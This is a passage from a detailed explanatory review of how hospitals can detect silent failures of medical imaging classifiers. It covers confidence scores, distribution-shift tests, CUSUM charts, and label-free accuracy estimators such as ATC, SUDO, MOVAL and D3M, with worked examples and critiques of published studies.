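| Transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.1 | 9.5 |

Using the better network reduced silent failures more than any change of confidence score did. Dropout's poor result on the transformer may not be due to the score, because that version of the network was trained with different settings and may have made more mistakes.

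On the WILDS camera-trap photographs, the convolutional network's area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), with softmax confidence scores, rose only from 6.2% to 7.0% at new traps. In Koh and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, F1 averaged over species fell by about a third. AURC counts every photograph equally, so it can stay low even when a model fails on rare species or, in medicine, rare diseases.

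Rounding can also spoil a softmax score. When a network gives many images probabilities very close to 1, the computer may store them all as exactly 1 and lose their order. With the transformer on Camelyon17, storing the outputs at low precision more than quadrupled the AURC.

### Newer tests

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate alternatives rarely detect errors better than softmax confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that the risk-coverage curve moved further from the ideal under distribution shift, including at an unseen Camelyon17 hospital.

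Thresholds are another weak point. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to predict whether thyroid nodules were malignant. The software recommended for or against a biopsy only if the networks agreed closely and the predicted probability of malignancy was high or low enough. Otherwise it referred the image to a radiologist. On a second dataset, with all settings unchanged, AUC fell from 0.938 to 0.787 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

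The software referred 31% of images from the first dataset and 84% from the second. This difference exaggerates the effect of the new data, because the agreement check was meant to pass 80% of images in the first case and only 50% in the second. The stricter setting would have referred about half the images or more even without a shift. Still, staff would at least notice a failure that caused so many referrals. On the first dataset, plain softmax ranked errors better than disagreement among the networks did, with an AURC of 3.1% against 4.5%.

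Chapagai and colleagues tested confidence scores at Stanford and in Hanoi, using the networks they had trained only at NIH. They measured confidence as the distance between a network's output and its threshold for flagging a finding. Across the three sites, the score's AUC for telling correct flags from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69. It was better at detecting missed findings, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.84. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were false by 6 to 14 percentage points. For one network in Hanoi, that share fell from 57% to 42%.

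They also tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, could improve the warning. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, but combining this measure with confidence barely helped. In Hanoi it made the warning worse for one network, because the link between concentration on the chest and a correct flag was the reverse of what it had been at NIH. False flags, like correct ones, were usually based on something inside the chest.

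Distance scores have shown some promise for detecting errors in organ outlines. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) reports that two such scores were competitive with established methods on prostate and brain MRI from several sites. The researchers ranked cases within each site, which is a sensible precaution because a score could look good in a pooled ranking just by identifying the site where the model does worst.

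Some newer systems give no confidence score. The medical vision-language models in *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) gave only an answer to each question about an image, so a hospital could not set a confidence threshold.

### Why a shortcut defeats the warning

A network that has learned to recognise the hospital can base its confidence on the wrong hospital's prevalence. In the earlier example, a patient with a certain shadow had a 9% chance of pneumonia at a hospital where 1.2% of X-rays showed it, and an 81% chance where 34.2% did. Suppose a new hospital has the higher prevalence, but its machines produce images like those of the low-prevalence hospital. The network gives each patient with the shadow a 9% chance of pneumonia, so it predicts "no pneumonia" with 91% confidence. About four in five of these predictions are wrong, and none would be referred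 if the confidence threshold were 90%.

Ranking the X-rays by confidence would still be useful, because the network is even more confident about patients without the shadow. The hospital would find about 80% of the missed pneumonias by rereading the least confident third of its X-rays, but it couldn't tell from any single score that it should reread so many. Measuring distance from the training data wouldn't help either, because the X-rays resemble the training images.

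A related problem arises in out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from land birds in photographs where the background often matched the bird. They then showed the networks scenes of water or land with no bird. On average, the networks classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds.

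A detector should reject these birdless scenes. Ming and colleagues set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary bird photographs, then measured the share of birdless scenes it also accepted. That share rose from 60% when background and bird were unrelated to 74% when they matched 90% of the time, but this rise is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between training runs. The share rose more for one set of unrelated scenes, from 20% to 57%.

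Distance scores greatly improved detection of unrelated images, the easier case, but only slightly improved detection of birdless scenes with a familiar background. When background and bird matched 70% of the time, the detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.8% of unrelated images and 69% of the birdless scenes, compared with 48% and 75% for softmax. Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that an input with the familiar background and no real sign of either class can receive arbitrarily high confidence.

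*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces SPROD, a newer detector built for this problem, and reports that it outperforms earlier methods. But the task is still to recognise pictures that belong to none of the known classes. A missed pneumonia at a new hospital belongs to a known class, so success at this task doesn't show that SPROD would catch it.

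An image can also look typical of the wrong class without any shortcut. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, combined distance from the training data with two other measures to detect altered images. Their score could not detect what they call imposters, such as a handwritten 5 that looks like a 2 when flipped upside down. They expect imposters to be rare among more complex images, but Bungert and colleagues found something similar in the skin photographs from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Some malignant lesions resembled benign ones because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The classifier classified them as benign with high confidence.

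## Tests for changes in inputs and outputs

A confidence score applies to one case at a time, but a hospital can also test whether a few hundred X-rays differ, as a group, from earlier ones. This test doesn't require correct diagnoses, and it can reveal changes that no single image would show. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of a model validated on eye photographs pooled from many hospitals and then used mostly on one kind of patient from that pool. The mix of patients has changed, but a search for unusual images finds nothing because each photograph resembles others in the pool. Such a change can matter because a model may perform better on some groups than others. In the paper's data, a network's sensitivity for diabetic eye disease ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

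### Comparing a batch with reference data

A two-sample test compares the reference data with a batch of new cases. It estimates how often two random samples from the same source would differ at least as much as these two do. The software raises an alarm if that would happen less than 5% of the time.

A common measure of the difference between two sets of images is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A neural network first converts each image into a list of numbers. The similarity of two images, a and b, is then

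k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between their lists and σ is usually the median distance between images. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The discrepancy compares the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups:

MMD² = mean k(reference, reference) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(reference, new)

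Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between pairs of reference images, 0.62 between pairs of new images, and 0.55 between a reference image and a new one. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.12. If both groups came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To judge whether 0.12 is large, the software shuffles all the images into two random groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the software raises an alarm.

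Another option is to train a classifier to tell new images from reference images, and raise an alarm if the classifier does better than chance on images it hasn't seen. In the tests by Koch and colleagues, this worked best overall. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a switch to lower-quality photographs. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a switch to all-female patients 79% of the time.

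### Testing the model's outputs

Black box shift detection applies a two-sample test to the model's outputs instead of the images, so a hospital can use it on a commercial product without access to the network inside. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced it in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, using the example of a pneumonia model that normally flags 0.1% of patients but flags 5% one January. They proved that if the disease looks the same as before, and the model can tell sick patients from healthy ones at all, the share of patients it flags changes if and only if prevalence changes.

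The proof doesn't cover a new scanner, because the scanner changes how the disease looks. The hypothetical pneumonia model flags 17.5% of X-rays at the fourth hospital, the same rate as at the training hospitals, so a test comparing flag rates would miss the failure.

Comparing the full range of probabilities gives the test more information. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the reference probabilities are below 0.3 but only 45% of the new ones are, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. A model that reports 14 findings needs 14 such tests, and the usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 14 to keep false alarms rare overall.

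*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many tests on handwritten digits and small photographs altered in various ways. Testing each output separately worked best, detecting 47% of the changes with 100 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000.

Results on medical images were more mixed. In the mammogram study by Roschewitz and colleagues, the output test missed most changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on image features detected at least 80% of them unless the network that produced the features was untrained. Output tests did best at detecting changes in prevalence, and feature tests detected fewer than half of those changes even with 1,000 images. At that sample size, the two kinds of test together detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of change.

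### Cumulative-sum charts

A small change that lasts for months may never be large enough to trigger an alarm in a single batch. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart can detect such a change because it adds up the evidence from case to case. Hospitals used these charts long before they had AI models. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, calculated how often newborns were in poor condition from 2001 to 2004 and then monitored births in 2005 for a rise or fall in the odds of poor condition.

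For an AI model, the chart can track errors where correct answers are available, or simply how often the model flags a finding. Let p be the expected probability of a flag. To detect a doubling of the odds, each new case changes the running total by

log 2 − log(1 + p) if the model flags it
−log(1 + p) if it does not

With p at 17.5%, as in the pneumonia example, each flagged case adds 0.53 to the total and each unflagged case subtracts 0.16. While the model flags patients at the expected rate, the total falls by about 0.04 per case on average. A common version of the chart resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. If the odds of a flag double, the model flags about 30% of patients and the total rises by about 0.05 per case on average until it crosses the alarm limit. A second chart can test for a halving of the odds.

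All of this depends on knowing the right value of p. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists among the method's assumptions that the average and spread before the change are known, but a hospital that has just installed a model doesn't know them.

### What to compare a new hospital with

Zech and colleagues found that X-rays from different hospitals are easy to tell apart, so a test that compared a new hospital's X-rays with the obvious reference, the data used to train or validate the model, would probably raise an alarm immediately. Staff would learn only that their X-rays differ from another hospital's. Collecting more images would make matters worse, because a larger sample makes the test more sensitive to harmless differences too.

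A test can raise an alarm even when the data should match. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly to the right. This difference did not harm the classifier. When the eye photographs came from patients with other eye diseases, the network's overall accuracy for diabetic eye disease fell from 94% to 90%, but its sensitivity rose from 66% to 82%. The hospital could not have learned of either change from an alarm. Newer tests are designed to respond only to harmful differences.

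A test may also miss a change that staff would consider important. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict who would die within two weeks. MMD, applied to the model's outputs, detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used on patients from academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. It also detected no shift when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. That result may be correct if the switch hardly affected the predictions, but it doesn't prove that the effect was small.

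The other possible reference is the new hospital's own first weeks. Using them prevents alarms caused by permanent, harmless differences, but it also hides any failure present from the start. If the fourth hospital calculates its normal values while the model is missing 40 of every 100 pneumonias, a chart won't raise an alarm as long as the model keeps missing 40. It might raise one when someone adjusts the X-ray machines and the model improves. A local baseline can show that nothing has changed since installation, but it can show that the model is working only if someone checks the model's accuracy during those first weeks.

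### COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital system

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested these methods on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, using a network that detected 14 findings. As COVID-19 arrived, they repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 from an earlier period. A test that applied MMD to image features and model outputs together detected the start of the first wave and, after a delay, its end. The network's average AUC stayed steady throughout.

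Less dramatic changes were much harder to detect with small samples. When the researchers added male patients to one group, the test never came close to an alarm with 500 images in each group, but with 4,000 it raised one once the added men made up 40% of the group. A small hospital could take months to collect that many X-rays. The test's sensitivity also depended on which patients were added. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took 30% more patients over 65.

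Kore and colleagues conclude that AUC is a poor way to detect changes in the data, and that a hospital should re-evaluate its model after an alarm. These conclusions are reasonable, but because AUC stayed steady, the alarm did not coincide with any measured loss of accuracy. The study shows that the test can detect a new disease in the X-rays, but not whether it can detect a failing model.

The study was also limited to change over time within one hospital system. Kore and colleagues define drift as a difference between cases from the same setting at different times, and treat performance at a new location as a separate question to settle before deployment. Their hospitals had years of earlier X-rays to use as a reference, and a hospital new to the model may have these too. But they had also fine-tuned the network on 10,000 of their own images, so their baseline did not come from an untested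 model at an unseen site.

### A monitoring system at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (September 2026) reported on a system that monitors commercial AI products inside hospitals. They ran two chest X-ray products on past images at two NHS trusts, which run hospitals in the United Kingdom. They used 898 X-rays from the first trust and 564 from the second. Each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results. The system monitored the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers agreed with the products.

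For the images, it used Hotelling's T², which measures how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for the usual spread. At the first trust it marked 78 X-rays as outliers, and about 90% of these had quality problems, such as poor positioning. But the researchers had set the limit slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so the system was bound to mark nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality. The average also came from those images, so if every X-ray at the trust had come from an unsuitable machine, the average would have shifted with them.

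The researchers used CUSUM charts to test the outputs for a doubling or halving of the odds of each finding, after adjusting for age and sex. They took the expected rates from early cases at the trust. The charts gave four signals at the first trust, three for one product and one for the other. The researchers set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not correct for running many charts. With 80 charts, chance alone would produce about four signals.

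Four readers at each trust also reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions, accepting or rejecting the product's findings. Agreement with the product was stable at the first trust. At the second, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the last, as estimated by the fitted model (p = 0.02), although no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers may have become too trusting, or they may have learned when the product was right. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no correct answers to compare with the readers' decisions.

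The monitoring data might have shown whether the images or outputs at the second trust had also changed, but the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract them too late. The authors include staff of Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

The study shows that such a system can run inside two hospital networks, but not that it would catch a real failure. The researchers had no correct answers to check against and knew of no failure in the data, so a system unable to detect failures could have produced the same results.

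### A new scanner or more disease

If a new scanner shifts all the model's scores up or down, a hospital may be able to shift them back. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call their method for this unsupervised prediction alignment. It works in three steps:

1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set and on unlabelled cases from the new scanner.
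2. Match the two distributions by rank, so that the score at the new scanner's 90th percentile, for example, corresponds to the score at the reference set's 90th percentile.
3. Convert every new score in this way and keep the original threshold.

The correction was tested on mammograms from three scanners that were not used to train the model. For one scanner, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 1.30 to 1.65 after the correction, where 1 is no better than chance and 2 is perfect. For the other two, the sum hardly changed, but the correction largely restored the intended balance between the two measures. About 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough to make the correction. The method can't repair a fall in AUC because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

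It also assumes that prevalence is about the same as in the reference set. Suppose the invented pneumonia model starts to flag 250 of every 1,000 X-rays instead of 175. Either of these situations could be the cause:

| Per 1,000 X-rays | More disease | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 100 |
| Sick patients flagged | 170 | 85 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 165 |
| Total flagged | 250 | 250 |

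Alignment would bring the total back to 175 in both cases. This would remove false alarms if the new scanner caused the rise. But if the cause was more disease, the model was working as before, and some of the 75 patients it stopped flagging would almost certainly have pneumonia. The right response to a change in prevalence is to recalibrate the model. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) describes how to do this from an estimate of the new prevalence, without labelled cases. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unknown.

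In their later study, Roschewitz and colleagues try to identify the cause of a shift. They estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resample the reference data to match it, and repeat the tests. If the difference in image features disappears, they attribute the shift to prevalence. If it remains, the images have changed, and the output test helps show whether prevalence has changed too. With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of shifts in both prevalence and images.

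Those figures come from changing the proportions of patients, scanners or sources within existing collections, so they may not hold for a scanner that is missing from the reference data. The prevalence estimate is least reliable when a new scanner has changed how the disease looks. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients.

None of these tests can detect a difference in labelling standards, because the images and the model's scores can be the same as before even when the correct answers differ.

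## Estimating accuracy without labels

After an alarm, a hospital knows that its X-rays or the model's outputs have changed, but not whether the model is making more mistakes. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy from the unlabelled X-rays and the model's outputs. These label-free estimates depend on assumptions that the hospital often can't check.

### Two hospitals with identical X-rays

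Suppose hospitals E and F each take 1,000 X-rays, and the two sets are identical. In each set, 100 images contain a faint shadow, and the model flags none of them. The shadows are old tuberculosis scars at E, where the model is right about all 100, but early pneumonia at F, where it is wrong about all 100. If it makes 50 mistakes on the other 900 images at both hospitals, its accuracy is 95% at E and 85% at F.

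A label-free method receives the same images and outputs from both hospitals, so it must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 95% would be ten points too high at F, and an estimate of 90% would be off by five points at both. More X-rays or a better algorithm would not help. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, acknowledge that this limit applies to their own method and do not expect any guarantee to cover every kind of shift.

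Three assumptions would each remove the ambiguity:

- Covariate shift, such as a change in patient mix: P(y|x) is the same, so developers can reweight their labelled cases to match the new hospital's images, provided those cases cover the same range.
- Prevalence shift, also called label shift: P(x|y) is the same, so sensitivity and specificity carry over. The hospital can work out its prevalence from the share of patients the model flags.
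- Preserved calibration: the model is as well calibrated at the new hospital as before, so average confidence equals accuracy.

Each assumption can hold at E or at F, but not at both. Choosing the wrong one gives a precise but false answer. Suppose the invented pneumonia model flags 25% of patients at a new hospital, and the staff assume prevalence shift. Using its sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90% from the training hospitals, they solve

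0.85 × prevalence + 0.10 × (1 − prevalence) = 0.25

and get a prevalence of 20%, which implies an accuracy of 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 89%. This is correct if the hospital really has more disease. In the earlier example where a new scanner caused the same rise in flags, the true accuracy was 82%. At the fourth hospital, where the model flags 17.5% of patients, the same calculation gives 89.5%, exactly its accuracy at the training hospitals. The true figure there is 84.5%.

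### Average and thresholded confidence

The simplest method averages the model's confidence over all the new predictions. If three predictions have confidences of 95%, 80% and 65%, the estimated accuracy is 80%. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so this estimate is usually too high.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for overconfidence using labelled cases from the training hospitals:

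1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out cases from those hospitals.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of those cases with higher confidence equals that accuracy.
3. At the new hospital, report the share of cases with confidence above the threshold.

In the invented example below, the model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right. The threshold is 75% because 900 of those 1,000 cases also have a confidence above 75%. One of the two new hospitals has blurrier images. The other has far more pneumonia than a network that has learned to recognise hospitals would predict from its images.

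| Per 1,000 X-rays | Training hospitals | Blurrier images | Misleading shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 75% | 900 | 800 | 900 |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistakes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Errors double at both new hospitals. At one, blurred images lower the network's confidence, and the estimated accuracy falls by the right amount. At the other, the network relies on a shortcut that fails there, but its confidence stays as high as before, so the estimated accuracy doesn't change.

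The 900 cases above the threshold at the training hospitals are not necessarily the 900 correct ones. If 60 of them are mistakes, 60 correct predictions must lie below the threshold. ATC assumes that mistakes above the threshold and correct predictions below it will also be equal in number at the new hospital.

### Agreement between models

Developers can also train several models on the same data and count how often they give the same answer. Suppose two pneumonia models agree on 75% of a new hospital's X-rays. Exactly one of them is wrong about each of the other X-rays, so their error rates must add up to at least 25%. This minimum requires no assumption about the hospital. The agreement rate doesn't give a corresponding maximum, because the models can agree on a wrong answer.

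Estimating accuracy without labels requires an assumption. One method extends accuracy-on-the-line, the pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data. Agreement rates between pairs of models often follow the same line as their accuracies. Since measuring agreement requires no labels, developers can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict each model's external accuracy from its internal accuracy. The method breaks down if the models have all learned the same shortcut.

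### Ranking models is an easier task

A method for estimating accuracy without labels can rank models correctly and still badly misestimate their accuracy. If it puts three models at 95%, 93% and 90% when their true accuracies are 75%, 70% and 62%, the ranking is correct but every estimate is at least 20 points too high. These results could help a hospital choose the best of the three products, but they would mislead a hospital that has already installed one and wants to know how accurate it is.

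*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten label-free methods rank models by accuracy. It applied them to 1,444 trained models on 29 datasets and calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and −1 means a reversed one. Two of the less well-known methods in the table are dispersion, which measures how far apart a network's features place the classes, and confidence optimal transport, which measures how far the network's predicted probabilities are from the mix of labels in held-out familiar data.

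| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Dispersion | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially degraded photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.903 | 0.980 |
| Camera traps | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.190 |
| Lymph-node slides (Camelyon17) | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.747 | 0.796 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | 0.782 | −0.786 |

Nine of the ten methods had correlations with actual accuracy above 0.7 on the degraded photographs. Two did on the slides from an unseen hospital, and none did on the camera traps. Agreement had the highest correlation on the degraded photographs and the lowest on the slides, where the models it rated highly tended to be less accurate. Earlier papers had often reported correlations above 0.95, but some had compared only models with the same architecture, which is easier.

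The chest X-ray result comes from testing the models on ill women, the group on which they performed worst, rather than on patients from a new hospital. Because everyone in that group is ill, its mix of labels is very different from that of the training data, which violates an assumption of the optimal transport method.

Yu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts cause the failures on such groups. To test this, they divided another image collection into groups without a strong shortcut and tried five methods on each group. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, although most of the five methods had already done well on the whole collection.

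### Pseudo-label discrepancy

SUDO, a method designed for clinical AI, tries to find out how thoroughly a model has separated sick patients from healthy ones. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, describe it as follows:

1. Sort the new hospital's cases by the model's predicted probability and divide them into equal groups.
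2. Temporarily label everyone in one group healthy. Add the same number of known sick patients from the training source, and train a small classifier to tell the two apart. Measure its AUC on other labelled cases from the training source.
3. Repeat with everyone in the group labelled sick and with known healthy patients added.
4. Subtract the second AUC from the first.

If the group is healthy, the classifier in step 2 is trained on correct labels and might reach an AUC of 0.85. The classifier in step 3 has to separate healthy people from other healthy people and might get 0.50, for a difference of 0.35. In an evenly mixed group, both classifiers do about equally well, so the difference is close to zero. To score the whole model, SUDO takes the absolute value of each difference and combines the groups, starting with those that have the most extreme probabilities.

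Because the score ignores the sign of the difference, a group made up almost entirely of sick patients can be given low probabilities by the model and still score as well as a correctly classified group. The small classifier may also learn to separate hospitals by their signatures, because the cases with temporary labels all come from one hospital and those with known labels from another. It would then be useless on the labelled test cases whichever temporary label the group was given, and the difference would be near zero even for a pure group.

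In August 2026, Larrea and colleagues used SUDO to rank six pretrained image models for detecting pneumonia at a Spanish hospital. None of the models had been trained on the hospital's X-rays. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model, using labelled X-rays from one of three American sources. For each source, SUDO's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the ranking by true AUC, which means it swapped one pair of adjacent models and ordered the rest correctly.

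A much simpler method, ranking the models by AUC on held-out cases from the American source, did about as well, with correlations of 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. When the models classified images from text prompts, with no extra training, the simpler method did better for two of the three sources.

SUDO's advantage appeared when held-out labels were scarce. With 100 held-out cases from the NIH source, its average correlation was 0.911, against 0.749 for the simple ranking. But the researchers kept the full training portion, about 3,800 labelled NIH cases, so the test does not represent a developer with only 100 labels. They also used the Spanish labels to resample the Spanish X-rays so that pneumonia was as common as in the American source. They describe this resampling as a control in the experiment, not a requirement of SUDO, but the study therefore did not test how SUDO performs when prevalence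 differs.

### How far the estimates miss

For a single installed model, the relevant figure is the gap between its estimated and true accuracy. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *ALSA* on photographs, text and citation networks, but not on hospital data. Estimates from thresholded confidence were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on a newly collected version of a standard photograph test, and by 41.6 points when the photographs came from a different kind of source. Estimates from average confidence were off by 3.6 and 38.7 points on the same two tests.

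The paper's own method, ALSA, uses a network's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. From labelled cases, it learns which regions of these outputs contain mostly correct predictions and which contain mostly mistakes. Its main version's accuracy estimates were off by 3.2 and 7.8 points on the same two tests, worse than thresholded confidence on the easy one and far better on the hard one. ALSA learns its regions from familiar data, so it too depends on a given output meaning the same thing at the new source.

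Estimates for hospital data are available from Li and colleagues, who introduced a tool called MOVAL in October 2026. It sets a separate threshold, or another correction, for each predicted class. If 95% of predictions are "benign", a single threshold mostly reflects those and may be badly wrong for the few predictions of melanoma. MOVAL's ensemble then averages several corrected scores. The researchers trained each model on one source and tested it on data from other institutions or scanners. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, for accuracy on skin lesions and for the Dice score on the other tasks:

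| Task | New data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | One threshold per class | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 collections | 20.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Heart outlines | 4 sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Prostate outlines | 5 datasets | 18.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Stroke lesions in the brain | 12 scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

MOVAL's estimates would be accurate enough to reveal a serious failure on three of the tasks, but nearly useless on stroke lesions. An artificial test would not have given warning of this, since the ensemble missed by only 2.1 points when the researchers altered familiar brain scans in 83 ways. Another combination they tried cut the error on the real scanners from 25.5 to 16.8 points, but a hospital without labels could not have known which combination to use.

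Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. Across the classification tests, most of which used altered everyday photographs, the ensemble's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision (the share of alarms that are correct). A hospital would usually care more about missed cases and false alarms than about overall accuracy.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for acquisition shift. They advise users to make sure labelling practices and types of patients match those in the validation data, and they expect the best results when prevalence is also similar. A hospital that has just installed a model may know little about any of these.

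### Monitoring disagreement with D3M

A hospital may not need an exact figure if it can get an alarm that responds only to harmful changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M for this. It looks for cases on which the training data leave the right answer open, so that slightly different versions of a model give different answers. It has three stages:

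1. Train: the developers give the network a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each case instead of a single set. Sampling from this range gives many versions of the model, and the deployed model uses their average.
2. Calibrate: they draw a batch of held-out cases from the training hospitals and sample 5,000 versions. For each version, they calculate the share of cases on which its answer differs from the deployed model's, and they record the highest share. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a reference list.
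3. Deploy: the software calculates the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above, say, the 90th percentile of the reference list.

If the maximum disagreement between model versions reaches 18% in only one in ten batches from the training hospitals, a new batch with 26% triggers an alarm. A two-sample test might flag any new scanner, but D3M should not if the versions still agree on its images. The reference list comes from the training hospitals, so a new site can use it from the first day without receiving any training data.

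D3M can still miss a failure caused by a shortcut. The versions share every layer except the last, so they use the same features. D3M also samples each version's answer from its predicted probabilities, so an answer with 97% probability seldom changes. If the network is confidently wrong at a new hospital, the versions will mostly give the same wrong answers.

### What the guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove their results for an idealised D3M that searches every model of a given type that has a low error rate on the training distribution. They assume two possible answers and the same labelling rule at both hospitals, so their results don't cover the example of hospitals E and F.

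With the alarm set at the 90th percentile, false alarms are guaranteed to stay near 10% only for "non-deteriorating" shifts, meaning those in which none of the low-error models disagrees with the deployed model more than before. The guarantee doesn't cover shifts that increase disagreement without reducing accuracy.

The proof connects disagreement with accuracy only if disagreement rises by at least twice the size of the shift. That size is defined as the largest change in the share of images belonging to any set. But the images on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than the size of the shift. No real shift can satisfy the condition, so the theory doesn't establish that an alarm means lower accuracy.

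D3M can also miss a loss of accuracy. If the deployed model was poorly trained, some low-error models may already disagree with it often on familiar cases. If the maximum disagreement at the new hospital is no higher, D3M detects the failure about as rarely as it gives false alarms, no matter how many cases it examines.

### Detection and false alarms in practice

The evidence for D3M is therefore mainly experimental. On Camelyon17, the researchers trained on slides from three hospitals and tested batches from the unseen fifth, where models are known to lose accuracy. Each method was set to allow 10% false alarms. The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm:

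| Method | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Two-sample test on image features (MMD) | 42% | 62% | 69% |
| Black box shift detection | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 14% | 26% | 82% |

Detectron also measures disagreement, but it has to train models at the new hospital using the original training data. D3M performed nearly as well without training models there or needing the original data.

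These detection rates make D3M look better than it would in practice, for two reasons. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for how well they detected deterioration, which a hospital could not do before a failure. They also discarded runs with more than 10% false alarms on familiar held-out cases, repeating the experiment until they had ten runs within that limit. A developer could apply the same check before release, but would have to retrain or adjust the monitor whenever it failed the check.

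D3M did worse on a small heart-disease dataset, which is closer to what a hospital buying a pooled model would face. The researchers trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. D3M raised an alarm for 38% of batches of ten patients, 25% of batches of 20 and 69% of batches of 50, with large differences between runs. A classifier trained to tell familiar patients from new ones detected 98% of the batches of 50. With 200 patients, D3M reached 99%.

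Both shifts in these datasets were harmful, so a method that reacts to any difference would do well on them. To test whether D3M can ignore a harmless change, the researchers predicted death within 14 days from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years. D3M rarely raised an alarm over those years and gave fewer false alarms than the methods it was compared with, although the paper shows the rates only as graphs.

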